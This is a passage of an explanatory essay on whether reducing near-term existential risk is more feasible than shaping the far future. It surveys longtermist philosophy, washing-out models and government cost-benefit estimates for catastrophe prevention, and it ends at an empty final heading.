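# Is reducing near-term existential risk more feasible than shaping the far future, given powerful commercial and state interests?

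## What is being compared

Existential risk reduction and far-future work both aim to improve humanity's long-term future. The first tries to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover, and the second tries to make later centuries better than they would otherwise be. People who give great weight to future generations disagree about which deserves the next donation or career, and much of the disagreement is about feasibility. Many of them think it is easier to prevent a catastrophe in the coming decades than to steer civilisation over centuries. Powerful interests complicate the comparison, because some companies and governments profit from the technologies that create the danger or rely on them for security.

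### The two kinds of work

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another irreversible loss of most of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why extinction alone makes too narrow a definition: Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world. Humanity survives in both cases, but the loss is on a similar scale. Extinction also needs the qualifier "premature", since the heat death of the universe will end humanity eventually whatever anyone does. Greaves therefore takes premature extinction as a benchmark and counts as existential any event about as bad, or worse. (The benchmark presupposes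 that extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers deny this, among them some who care much more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness.)

Near-term existential risk reduction is work to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next few decades. Most of it concerns technology, especially nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives two examples. One is preparing for pandemics, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment. The other is research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The term excludes work on AI's everyday harms, such as biased hiring software.

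Far-future work aims to make the future better over centuries or longer, by means other than preventing a near-term catastrophe. Its usual goal is a trajectory change: a lasting change in how good the future is if no existential catastrophe occurs. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The value of changing the trajectory is the area between the old curve and the new one, so a slight improvement that lasts for a million years can be worth more than a large one that fades within a century.

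There are fewer concrete proposals for far-future work. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, suggests a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there, so that countries and companies don't divide them up before anyone has thought carefully about who should have them. It also suggests reauthorisation clauses in major treaties, for example on the rights of digital beings (software minds that might matter morally), so that states would have to renew the rules or let them lapse. Campaigners could press for either measure today. Both address the risk of lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state of affairs it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

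Other writers divide the two categories differently, so their claims are easy to misread. In March 2025 the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a week-long debate on whether to put extra effort into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which we survive. The forum's *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) put a permanent dictatorship on the "improving" side, because humanity could survive under one. In a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill similarly separated the length of humanity's future from its average value, and objected that the phrase "existential risk" blurs the two. Under the definitions above, however, preventing a dictatorship counts as near-term existential risk reduction if the dictatorship might permanently destroy most of humanity's potential within a few decades. Forethought's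 *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) uses the labels "Surviving" and "Flourishing" for a division close to this one.

Some projects could both reduce near-term existential risk and shape the far future. One commenter on the forum's announcement pointed out that preventing an AI takeover might be the most valuable thing to do both for humanity's survival and for the quality of its future if it survives. Because of this overlap, a comparison has to consider an action's separate effects on survival and on the quality of the future, as well as the category it is assigned to.

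### Strong longtermism and Maxipok

Most people in this debate accept, or at least take seriously, strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important decisions people make today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put this more exactly. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and has much larger benefits there than in the near future. They suggest that the far future begins about 100 years from now. It gets this weight because it could contain many more lives than the near future. Their smallest scenario has 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, or 10¹⁴ lives, and only one ten-thousandth of them are in the coming century.

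"Near-term" describes when an existential catastrophe might happen. Most of the people who would benefit from preventing it would live long afterwards, as would most of those who would benefit from a wise treaty on space. A strong longtermist can therefore favour either kind of work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed Maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", as a rule of thumb for anyone who wants to do good impartially. Every future without an existential catastrophe counts as OK, so the rule amounts to making such a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Bostrom acknowledged that there are other moral aims. A person who follows Maxipok will spend nothing on trajectory change for its own sake. MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule, arguing that futures without a catastrophe could still differ greatly and lastingly in value.

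The case for risk reduction can also be made more cautiously. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument for longtermism relies on a few technological risks, and so supports only "minimal longtermism", the claim that key decision-makers should direct significantly more resources to those risks. They treat the claim that there are many other good ways to improve the far future separately, and regard the arguments for it as more speculative.

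### Importance, neglectedness and two kinds of feasibility

Effective altruists commonly compare problems by three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, defines them roughly as follows. Importance, or scale, is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the problem. Tractability, or solvability, is how much of the problem a given amount of extra effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how few resources the problem already receives, since people tend to take the best opportunities first and later effort achieves less. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the weight that 80,000 Hours puts on the last factor, gives all three as ratios:

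- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. A problem can do very well on two factors and still be a poor choice. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health and has only a few institutes working on its causes, but which many scientists believe is very hard to solve.

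Tractability already includes the probability of success, so under this framework a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem gets the same score as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. But a project can fail for two different reasons, and calling it "tractable" doesn't make clear which one the speaker has in mind.

Technical feasibility is the chance that a measure works if people adopt it and carry it out. Political feasibility is the chance that those with the power to adopt it do so and keep to it. The chance of success is the product of the two. Suppose an international cap on the computing power used to train AI models would have an 80 per cent chance of working, but states have only a 5 per cent chance of adopting it and keeping to it. Its chance of success is 4 per cent. Suppose also that a research programme has a 10 per cent chance of producing a safety technique that works,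 and AI companies would have a 60 per cent chance of using it. Its chance of success is 6 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that a measure with much higher technical feasibility can still be less likely to succeed.

Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, remarked that technical feasibility can be defined by definite constraints, whereas people generally use "political feasibility" much less precisely. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Degrees of feasibility are more useful for comparing projects. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, treated political feasibility, in one of its senses, as a probability for each policy alternative. Dror listed the capacities and intentions of the main actors among the things that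 shape it. Here those actors include AI companies and the governments of large states.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing technical feasibility with political feasibility. People who call near-term risks tractable because we know roughly where they come from are talking mostly about technical feasibility, while those who reply that companies would lobby against the necessary law are talking about political feasibility, so both can be right. The distinction also applies to far-future work. A treaty on space could fail politically if a later government repeals it, or technically if it stays in force but its effects fade until the future is no different than it would have been without the treaty.

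Political feasibility also varies within each kind of work. A foundation can pay for protective equipment or alignment research without anyone's permission, as Forethought's *Basic Case* notes, while governing space or settling the rights of AI systems generally requires regulation, often international. But a legal limit on AI development is also a form of near-term risk reduction, and it requires governments to act.

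### Putting the gains on one scale

MacAskill and Assadi supply a formula for comparing what the two kinds of work would achieve. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action under consideration, and b marks a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money. If a future after a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is PxKx with the action and PbKb without it. Subtract the baseline value, then add and subtract PxKb, and the gain splits into two parts:

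(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Forethought calls the first term the action's existential impact, which is the part of the gain that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. It calls the second term the action's trajectory impact, which is the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. A single project, such as preventing an AI takeover, can have both kinds of impact.

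Take a baseline with P = 0.90 and K = 100, in arbitrary units of value.

| Result | P | K | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 100 | 90.0 | – |
| Safer future | 0.91 | 100 | 91.0 | 1.0 |
| Better future | 0.90 | 102 | 91.8 | 1.8 |

Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Raising the value of the future by two units gains 0.90 × 2 = 1.8, so in this example improving the future is worth more. The ranking depends on the starting point, because an improvement to the future counts only if there is no catastrophe first. If P were 0.50, the same two units would gain 1.0, the same as one more percentage point of safety.

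The example assumes success. Suppose instead that an effort to raise P to 0.91 has an even chance of success and otherwise changes nothing, so its expected gain is 0.5. An effort to raise K to 102 would then need a chance of success above about 28 per cent to be the better choice (0.5 divided by 1.8). Those chances cannot be calculated from the formula because they depend on technical and political feasibility, and it remains an open question which of the two results people can achieve.

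There are three main positions on this question. David Manheim's *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025) holds that reducing existential risk is significantly more tractable than improving the value of the future. MacAskill and Assadi hold that people alive today can also substantially improve the long-term future by influencing which values and institutions become permanent. Critics who focus on power and money object that even near-term measures may fail, because companies and governments benefit from the dangerous activities.

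## The argument that near-term risks are easier to reduce

People who rank reducing near-term existential risk above far-future work usually argue that its effects are easier to predict. Researchers can name the technologies most likely to destroy humanity in the next few decades, and preventing that destruction would obviously keep people alive. Nobody can predict as confidently how a treaty or moral campaign today will have changed the world by 2500.

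### Known dangers and open-ended futures

During the EA Forum's debate week, Manheim argued that near-term risks are easier to reduce. The debate question was about extinction, but the argument concerns existential risk in general. Researchers already know the most plausible sources of danger, and people have at least some ways of reducing them, if only by not causing the catastrophe. Fields such as biosecurity and AI safety also offer specific points at which to intervene.

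Humanity could survive in an open-ended range of futures, which nobody has described well. These futures are hard to explore because the possibilities keep branching. They are even harder to influence, because interventions have their intended effect less reliably in more complex systems, especially over several centuries. Manheim adds that most interventions would plausibly do good in many futures and harm in many others, and that we are unlikely to learn how probable each future is.

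A hypothetical treaty shows why the sign of an intervention's effect matters. Dividing the resources of space among today's states might prevent a war in one future and entrench a tyranny in another. If the treaty has a 55 per cent chance of gaining ten units of value and otherwise loses ten, its expected value is +1. At 45 per cent, its expected value is −1. A campaigner who cannot tell 45 from 55 per cent doesn't know whether to support the treaty. Nobody has this difficulty with a large asteroid on course for Earth, because preventing the impact is clearly better.

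Manheim sees no strong precedent for guiding a complex civilisation over thousands of years, and thinks an abrupt change in technology or values could upset any plan. The one exception he makes is avoiding extinction. His post is short and contains no estimates, so it supports a ranking of the two kinds of work but doesn't show how large the gap is.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney reach a similar judgement and explain more fully why extinction is an exception. The further ahead we look, the harder it is to predict what the world will be like if we do nothing or what a particular action will change, so trying to influence the far future generally looks intractable. But extinction is permanent, because once there are no humans left, no later government or movement can reverse it. Unlike most other proposals, preventing extinction therefore doesn't require a theory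 of how the next thousand years of politics will preserve the result.

They therefore think the standard case for longtermism supports only its minimal form. The alternative, expansive longtermism, recognises many more kinds of useful action, applies to many more decisions and would justify spending far more money.

On the minimal view, the only way to improve the far future significantly may be to reduce a few technological risks fairly directly, for instance by funding AI safety research. On the expansive view, there are many varied ways. Greaves and Tarsney find it plausible that investing money for philanthropists in later centuries or helping humanity settle space would work. They doubt that faster economic growth would do much, because welfare on Earth will probably level off eventually and growth would only make that happen sooner. They are very uncertain about permanent improvements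 to moral values or political institutions, because huge numbers of people have pushed these in competing directions for thousands of years and no clear mechanism makes an improvement last. But reducing technological risk is itself a broad category. It includes improving forecasting and bringing weak national health systems up to the minimum standard of the International Health Regulations, so that doctors detect a new pandemic quickly wherever it starts.

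The expansive view also makes the far future the main consideration in nearly all decisions. Minimal longtermism concerns philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers. Higher authorities or the courts would block a transport minister who tried to give the bus budget to AI safety researchers, so that option isn't really open. Greaves and Tarsney consider an argument from "many levers" for the wider claim. Economic growth, education and social norms probably all make some difference to the far future, and almost any choice, even what to eat for breakfast, slightly affects one of them. They find the argument suggestive but inconclusive.

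Minimal longtermism might call for spending less than 2 per cent of world GDP on the far future, whereas expansive longtermism would still hold if more than half of world GDP were already going to it. How much spending is justified depends on how quickly returns diminish. For illustration, Greaves and Tarsney assume that each doubling of spending brings the same additional benefit, that the world now spends 0.001 per cent of its GDP on existential risk, and that the only other use for money is present consumption. The best level of spending is then just under 0.25 per cent of world GDP if an extra dollar of risk reduction does 10 times as much good as a dollar for someone in extreme poverty, and about 71 per cent if it does 10,000 times as much good. Existential risk reduction could therefore be the more tractable choice for the next million dollars but lose that advantage long before another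 trillion is spent.

### Washing out

A project can succeed and still not change the far future, because its effects may eventually fade away. This is called washing out. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models washing out for projects that try to move the world into a better state and keep it there.

A project to shape the far future needs two kinds of persistence. The better state has to last once people achieve it, and the worse state would have had to last if they had failed. A constitutional reform has no lasting effect if a later government repeals it, or if other campaigners would have won the same reform fifty years later anyway, since from then on the world is the same either way. Similarly, preventing human extinction has no lasting effect if a later existential catastrophe occurs, or if something would have replaced humans, such as another intelligent species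 that evolved on Earth.

Tarsney assumes that events of either sort arrive at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is then e^(−rt), and adding up that chance over all future time gives the average duration of the effect:

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r

| Yearly rate r | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
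|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | about 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | practically zero |
| One in a million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |

In the model, these durations start 1,000 years from now, so they apply only if a project changes the state of the world at that date.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million to find out what such durations are worth. Spending it on public health in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. For spending it on reducing existential risk, Tarsney uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate. It assumes that all human labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of surviving that period by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, so the grant would raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

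If humanity stays on Earth and produces about as much value each year as it does now, the existential risk grant is better than the health grant only when r is below roughly 1.2 in 100 million. If humanity spreads to other stars, more is at stake as time passes, and the threshold rises to about 1.35 in 10,000. When r is one in a million, the existential risk grant is worth about a hundredth as much as the health grant if humanity stays on Earth, and 47 million times as much if it spreads to other stars. These results also depend on pessimistic inputs. If $1 million could instead lower the risk by one in ten billion, and a civilisation confined to the Solar System held 100 times today's value, the existential risk grant would be better at a rate as high as 0.6 per cent a year.

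Tarsney argues that r is probably higher for changes in institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo such changes relatively easily, or make them if we fail to. This favours risk reduction over far-future work. If r were 1 per cent for a reform and one in a million for survival, the effect on survival would last 10,000 times longer on average. However, nobody has measured either rate, and Tarsney offers the difference as an intuition. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, a forum thread about the paper, a commenter called MichaelA took the model as a reason to give slightly less priority to existential risks other than extinction, since a dictatorship that seems permanent, for example, might still fall.

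The claim that extinction locks itself in has a gap, because preventing extinction once doesn't make survival permanent. If humanity escapes an engineered pandemic in 2040, it could still die out in a nuclear war in 2140. The most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knows of, from the astronomer Martin Rees, is that humanity has an even chance of surviving the century. That is a risk of about 0.7 per cent a year, and if it never fell, preventing one catastrophe would give humanity about 145 more years on average. People who claim much larger benefits often rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. Tarsney calls it plausible but highly speculative. The risks that worry researchers most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, and new technology may create others.

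### Doubts about the very long run

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applies the same doubt to claims about the long-run benefits of reducing risk. He concludes that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead. One of his arguments is that if there is even a small chance that every action has infinitely many good and bad effects, their total is undefined, and adding a finite benefit leaves it undefined. A longtermist can avoid this problem by ignoring whatever happens after the heat death of the universe, on the grounds that we know nothing about it, but a critic can then ask why our ignorance doesn't justify an earlier cut-off.

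Schwitzgebel also argues that we are clueless about which actions are good over such periods, and shows how easily one can build a case for a terrible one. If a nuclear war had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but would frighten any survivors into reducing existential risk from 2 per cent a century to 1.9 per cent, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 14.0 per cent with the war and 13.3 per cent without it. Schwitzgebel argues that longtermists' own calculations depend on similar stories, which nobody has a good way to check.

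The remaining argument concerns how much of the effect of reducing risk today would last, assuming the effect is good. A donation can produce extra lives in a billion years only if an unbroken chain of events connects the two. If the chain had a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, the odds of it lasting that long would be below one in 10 to the power of a million. Even if the chance of a break fell to 1 per cent per million years, only about 0.004 per cent of such chains would last a billion years.

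In an earlier essay, *Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel had made the related argument that humanity cannot survive a risk of 1 in 100 per century for a million years. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) calls the essay's objections interesting but unpersuasive. Schwitzgebel's arithmetic is right, since the chance of surviving that long is about 2 in 10⁴⁴, but the calculation treats the rate as known. Someone might be 99 per cent sure that the yearly risk will stay at 1 in 10,000, which gives an average future of 10,000 years, and leave a 1 per cent chance that it will settle at 1 in 100 million. The average over both possibilities is about a million years, and almost all of it comes from the less likely one.

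Tarsney finds the same pattern when comparing grants. A one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is then no higher than one in a million, is enough to make the existential risk grant worth 47 times the health grant. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because the whole advantage may rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Reforms can benefit from uncertainty about r too, because a small chance that a reform becomes permanent would dominate the estimate of its value in the same way. Forethought's answer to washing out depends on this kind of lock-in.

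Schwitzgebel still supports much of what longtermists recommend in practice, because he thinks work on AI risk and climate change is plausibly good over the next thousand years. Shortening the horizon probably favors risk reduction over shaping the far future. Preventing an extinction in 2040 saves billions of people who are already alive, so it has an ordinary cost-benefit justification, while a reform intended to bring benefits after several thousand years loses most of its justification.

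### From known danger to working remedy

In a comment on Manheim's post, Nuño Sempere questioned whether we know the sources of existential risk as well as the argument requires. Sempere cited the abstract of a review Manheim had relied on, by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) in *Extinction of the Human Species*. According to the abstract, extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, which leaves "deep uncertainty". Sempere doubted that anyone could say how much of the risk comes from identified dangers and how much from unknown ones. Manheim replied that the abstract also distinguishes external threats, such as asteroids, from human-made ones, and that the human-made ones are critical. This distinction narrows down where to look for risks, but it doesn't show how much of the total risk comes from unknown dangers.

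Researchers can also identify a danger without knowing how large it is or how to reduce it. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of researchers thought extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, whereas Toby Ord put the existential risk from this source as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. Another commenter, Tyler John, suggested that people could shape the far future predictably by building very powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals. Manheim asked why anyone should think aligning superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any human) is tractable, and called success deeply unlikely. This scepticism is a problem for Manheim's own comparison, because AI is one of the best-known sources of existential risk. If nobody can make superintelligent systems safe, the main way left to reduce that risk is not to build them.

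Efforts to reduce near-term risk also get poor feedback. If a programme halved the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through fifty years without one would rise from about 90 to about 95 per cent. The people running it would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it works from fifty years without a catastrophe. They could measure intermediate results, such as how fast laboratories detect a new virus, but they would have to assume a connection between those results and the chance of catastrophe. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, recommends robust, well-supported measures against existential risk and warns against highly speculative ones, partly because the speculative ones have no clear test of success. By that standard, some efforts to reduce near-term risk are as doubtful as much of the work on the far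 future.

Forecasters have had trouble even with short-term questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers predictions made in 2022 by 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and subject experts 8.6 per cent. Individual forecasters did no better overall than a rule that assumed nothing would change, although combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so it is little help in deciding whose risk estimates to trust.

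The tournament is a reason to be less confident about near-term risk, and probably a stronger reason to be less confident about the far future. Tarsney notes that forecasts generally become less accurate as they reach further ahead, and knows of no collection of forecasts that could be used to measure accuracy over more than a century.

It can also be unclear whether an action meant to reduce risk helps or harms. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* points out that a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could let a state steer one towards an enemy. The paper raises a similar doubt about NATO's support for Ukraine, which might make nuclear war with Russia more likely now, though withdrawing it might teach other dictators that nuclear threats work. Faster economic growth could shorten the dangerous period before humanity becomes secure, but it could also bring advanced AI before the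 governments and companies that control it have developed better values. Greaves and Tarsney find the overall effect unclear. Some AI safety research may have backfired similarly: a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, which could draw more money into building stronger models. These cases weaken the contrast with far-future work but don't remove it, because people who disagree about asteroid deflection still agree on what they are trying to prevent.

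### What past reforms show

The commenter Nick Laing agreed with Manheim and listed deliberate efforts that had improved the future, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, nuclear treaties, the ban on poison gas, the civil rights movement and access to free HIV treatment. Laing thought campaigners had mostly achieved these through concrete changes to laws and cultural norms in their own time. Some such changes are hard to reverse once people benefit from them, and Laing gave the example of Obamacare, the American health insurance reform. Laing struggled to see how far-future work could succeed any other way.

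Manheim mostly agreed, but thought Laing had overstated the role of community organising relative to changes in elite opinion. Laing replied that elites had been divided on HIV treatment, civil rights and women's suffrage, and that campaigners may have forced them to act. By the end, they largely agreed that organising helps, but that some of the listed changes happened without it and nobody can establish what would have happened otherwise.

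That last difficulty limits what we can infer from the list about the far future. If economic change would have ended slavery within another century, the abolitionists spared millions of people terrible suffering but may have made little difference to the year 3000. The oldest of these reforms are only about two centuries old, and the list includes only successes, so we can't tell from it how often similar campaigns failed. Two of the entries, the nuclear treaties and the ban on poison gas, are attempts to control dangerous weapons, so they support the case for risk reduction at least as much. The history does give some support to Laing's practical advice. A campaigner who hopes to influence distant centuries can choose a change that a legislature could make this decade, and will then at least find out whether the first step succeeded.

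### The missing political premise

Predictability bears mainly on technical feasibility. Manheim's simplest remedy, not causing the catastrophe, also requires the people who might cause it to hold back, and what they would have to give up varies greatly. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and preventing an impact doesn't threaten any industry. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. That halt would end one line of research, whereas halting the most advanced AI would require companies to give up products they expect to sell and governments to give up a technology they want for defence. Greaves and Tarsney include legal regulation of dangerous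 technologies among the ways society could reduce existential risk, but they don't estimate how likely any government is to adopt it.

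## The argument that self-interest is enough to motivate action

An existential catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, or ruin their lives. Voters and governments therefore have a selfish reason to prevent it, even if they don't care about the far future. Work to shape the far future can rarely appeal to self-interest, because most of the people it would benefit don't exist yet and can't vote or pay taxes.

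### A danger to people alive today

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people who want support for AI safety should start with the risk that AI might kill the listener and everyone the listener knows, rather than with the moral worth of distant descendants. The same argument applies to pandemics and nuclear war, since most projects in those fields aim to prevent disasters 10 to 30 years away. Alexander thinks that people who plan carefully for the next century will nearly always choose the same projects as longtermists. The exceptions he gives are tiny increases in economic growth that compound over centuries and gradual changes to civilisation's values, both of which aim to shape the far future.

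Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who doesn't really identify as a longtermist, made a similar case in *Post 45* (2022). Nanda thinks people have enough reason to act if they believe that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within their lifetime, or that engineered pathogens have at least a 0.1 per cent chance.

But people act on a danger only if they believe in it. Replying to Alexander, MacAskill cited tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which educated members of the public reacted about as well to messages about longtermism as to messages about existential risk. When the testers asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last.

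### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley work out what self-interest would justify. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people.

They take their risk estimates for the next 100 years from Toby Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. If that risk is constant over the century, it is 1.85 per cent per decade. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an event that killed at least 5 billion would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Americans alive today therefore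 have about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

The chapter proposes a package for the decade that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and only $10 billion is for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. Shulman and Thornley allow $400 billion for the whole package. The AI money pays for research, and the package places no limits on what AI companies may build.

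Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of that risk. They have no model for this figure. They ask the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit our present evidence, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

To put a price on the lives saved, they use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value. They also discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in official guidance, and assume that the government pays everything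 at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years:

- American lives saved: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
- value of those lives: 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- value after discounting: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Some of it goes to Americans not yet born, but the share for those alive in 2025 is about $517 billion, which exceeds the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley consider these inputs too pessimistic. With a reduction of 0.5 points, the $11.8 million figure and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

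### Results with a risk or reduction ten times smaller

The benefit is proportional to the reduction in risk, so it is easy to recalculate.

| Reduction in risk over the decade | Benefit ÷ cost at $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | Benefit ÷ cost at $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 points | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 points | 0.16 | 0.4 |

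The package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points with the cautious values in the middle column, or about 0.025 points with Shulman and Thornley's preferred values in the last column. If it achieves only a tenth of the cautious 0.1-point reduction, or 0.01 points, it fails the test in both columns. If it achieves a tenth of the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, or 0.05 points, it passes only with their preferred values.

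A smaller initial risk leaves less to remove. Suppose the risk is 0.185 per cent per decade instead of 1.85 per cent. If the package still removes a twentieth of it, the reduction is only about 0.01 percentage points and the package fails. To achieve the original reduction of 0.1 points, it would have to remove more than half of the risk.

The pandemic measures can be justified without these guesses. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering their yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. Most of the package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the risk of a global catastrophe were negligible. The AI research has no comparable record of past disasters to support it.

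Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated how much a country that cares only about its present citizens should spend to reduce the risk from AI alone. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over about a decade, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With a life valued at $10 million, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, the best level falls to 8.3 per cent. At 0.1 per cent it is zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

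### Why cost-benefit analysis might be achievable

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to ask governments to fund every measure against global catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, but no more than citizens are willing to pay for. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would have to go much further. It might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, or might build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut programmes such as Social Security. Shulman and Thornley expect that most citizens would stop supporting such a government.

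Under a cost-benefit policy, people would pay little more than they would for their own safety, and officials already know the method. Executive orders since the Reagan administration have required US agencies to conduct cost-benefit analyses of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules because agencies gave the results too little weight. But these requirements mainly prevent agencies from imposing overly costly rules. They don't oblige Congress to fund a worthwhile programme, and Shulman and Thornley's package consists mostly of spending.

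They also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. Many of the best measures, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, would pass the test anyway. Further measures would achieve less, partly because they overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research could halve the first chance and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

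Some measures mainly help later generations, such as refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation. Government spending on these would depend on how much citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion annually. Longtermists could try to persuade citizens to pay more, but they would promise not to push governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

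Shulman and Thornley's claim that this achieves almost as much is a judgement, which they illustrate with a graph that isn't to scale. The claim is least certain for AI. If research can make advanced AI safe, $10 billion might buy most of the available risk reduction. But if the only reliable protection is to delay the technology for decades, people alive today would give up new medicines and other products, so the measure that reduces risk most might fail the test.

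Shulman and Thornley admit that self-interest doesn't automatically produce action. People find a global catastrophe hard to imagine, and anyone who campaigns against one bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians have little incentive to raise the subject either. Shulman and Thornley think committed campaigners can overcome this, as environmentalists did over about six decades. But they also note that President Biden's Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, and that this money was cut before the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, during a pandemic that has killed more than a million Americans.

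### Present lives and global health

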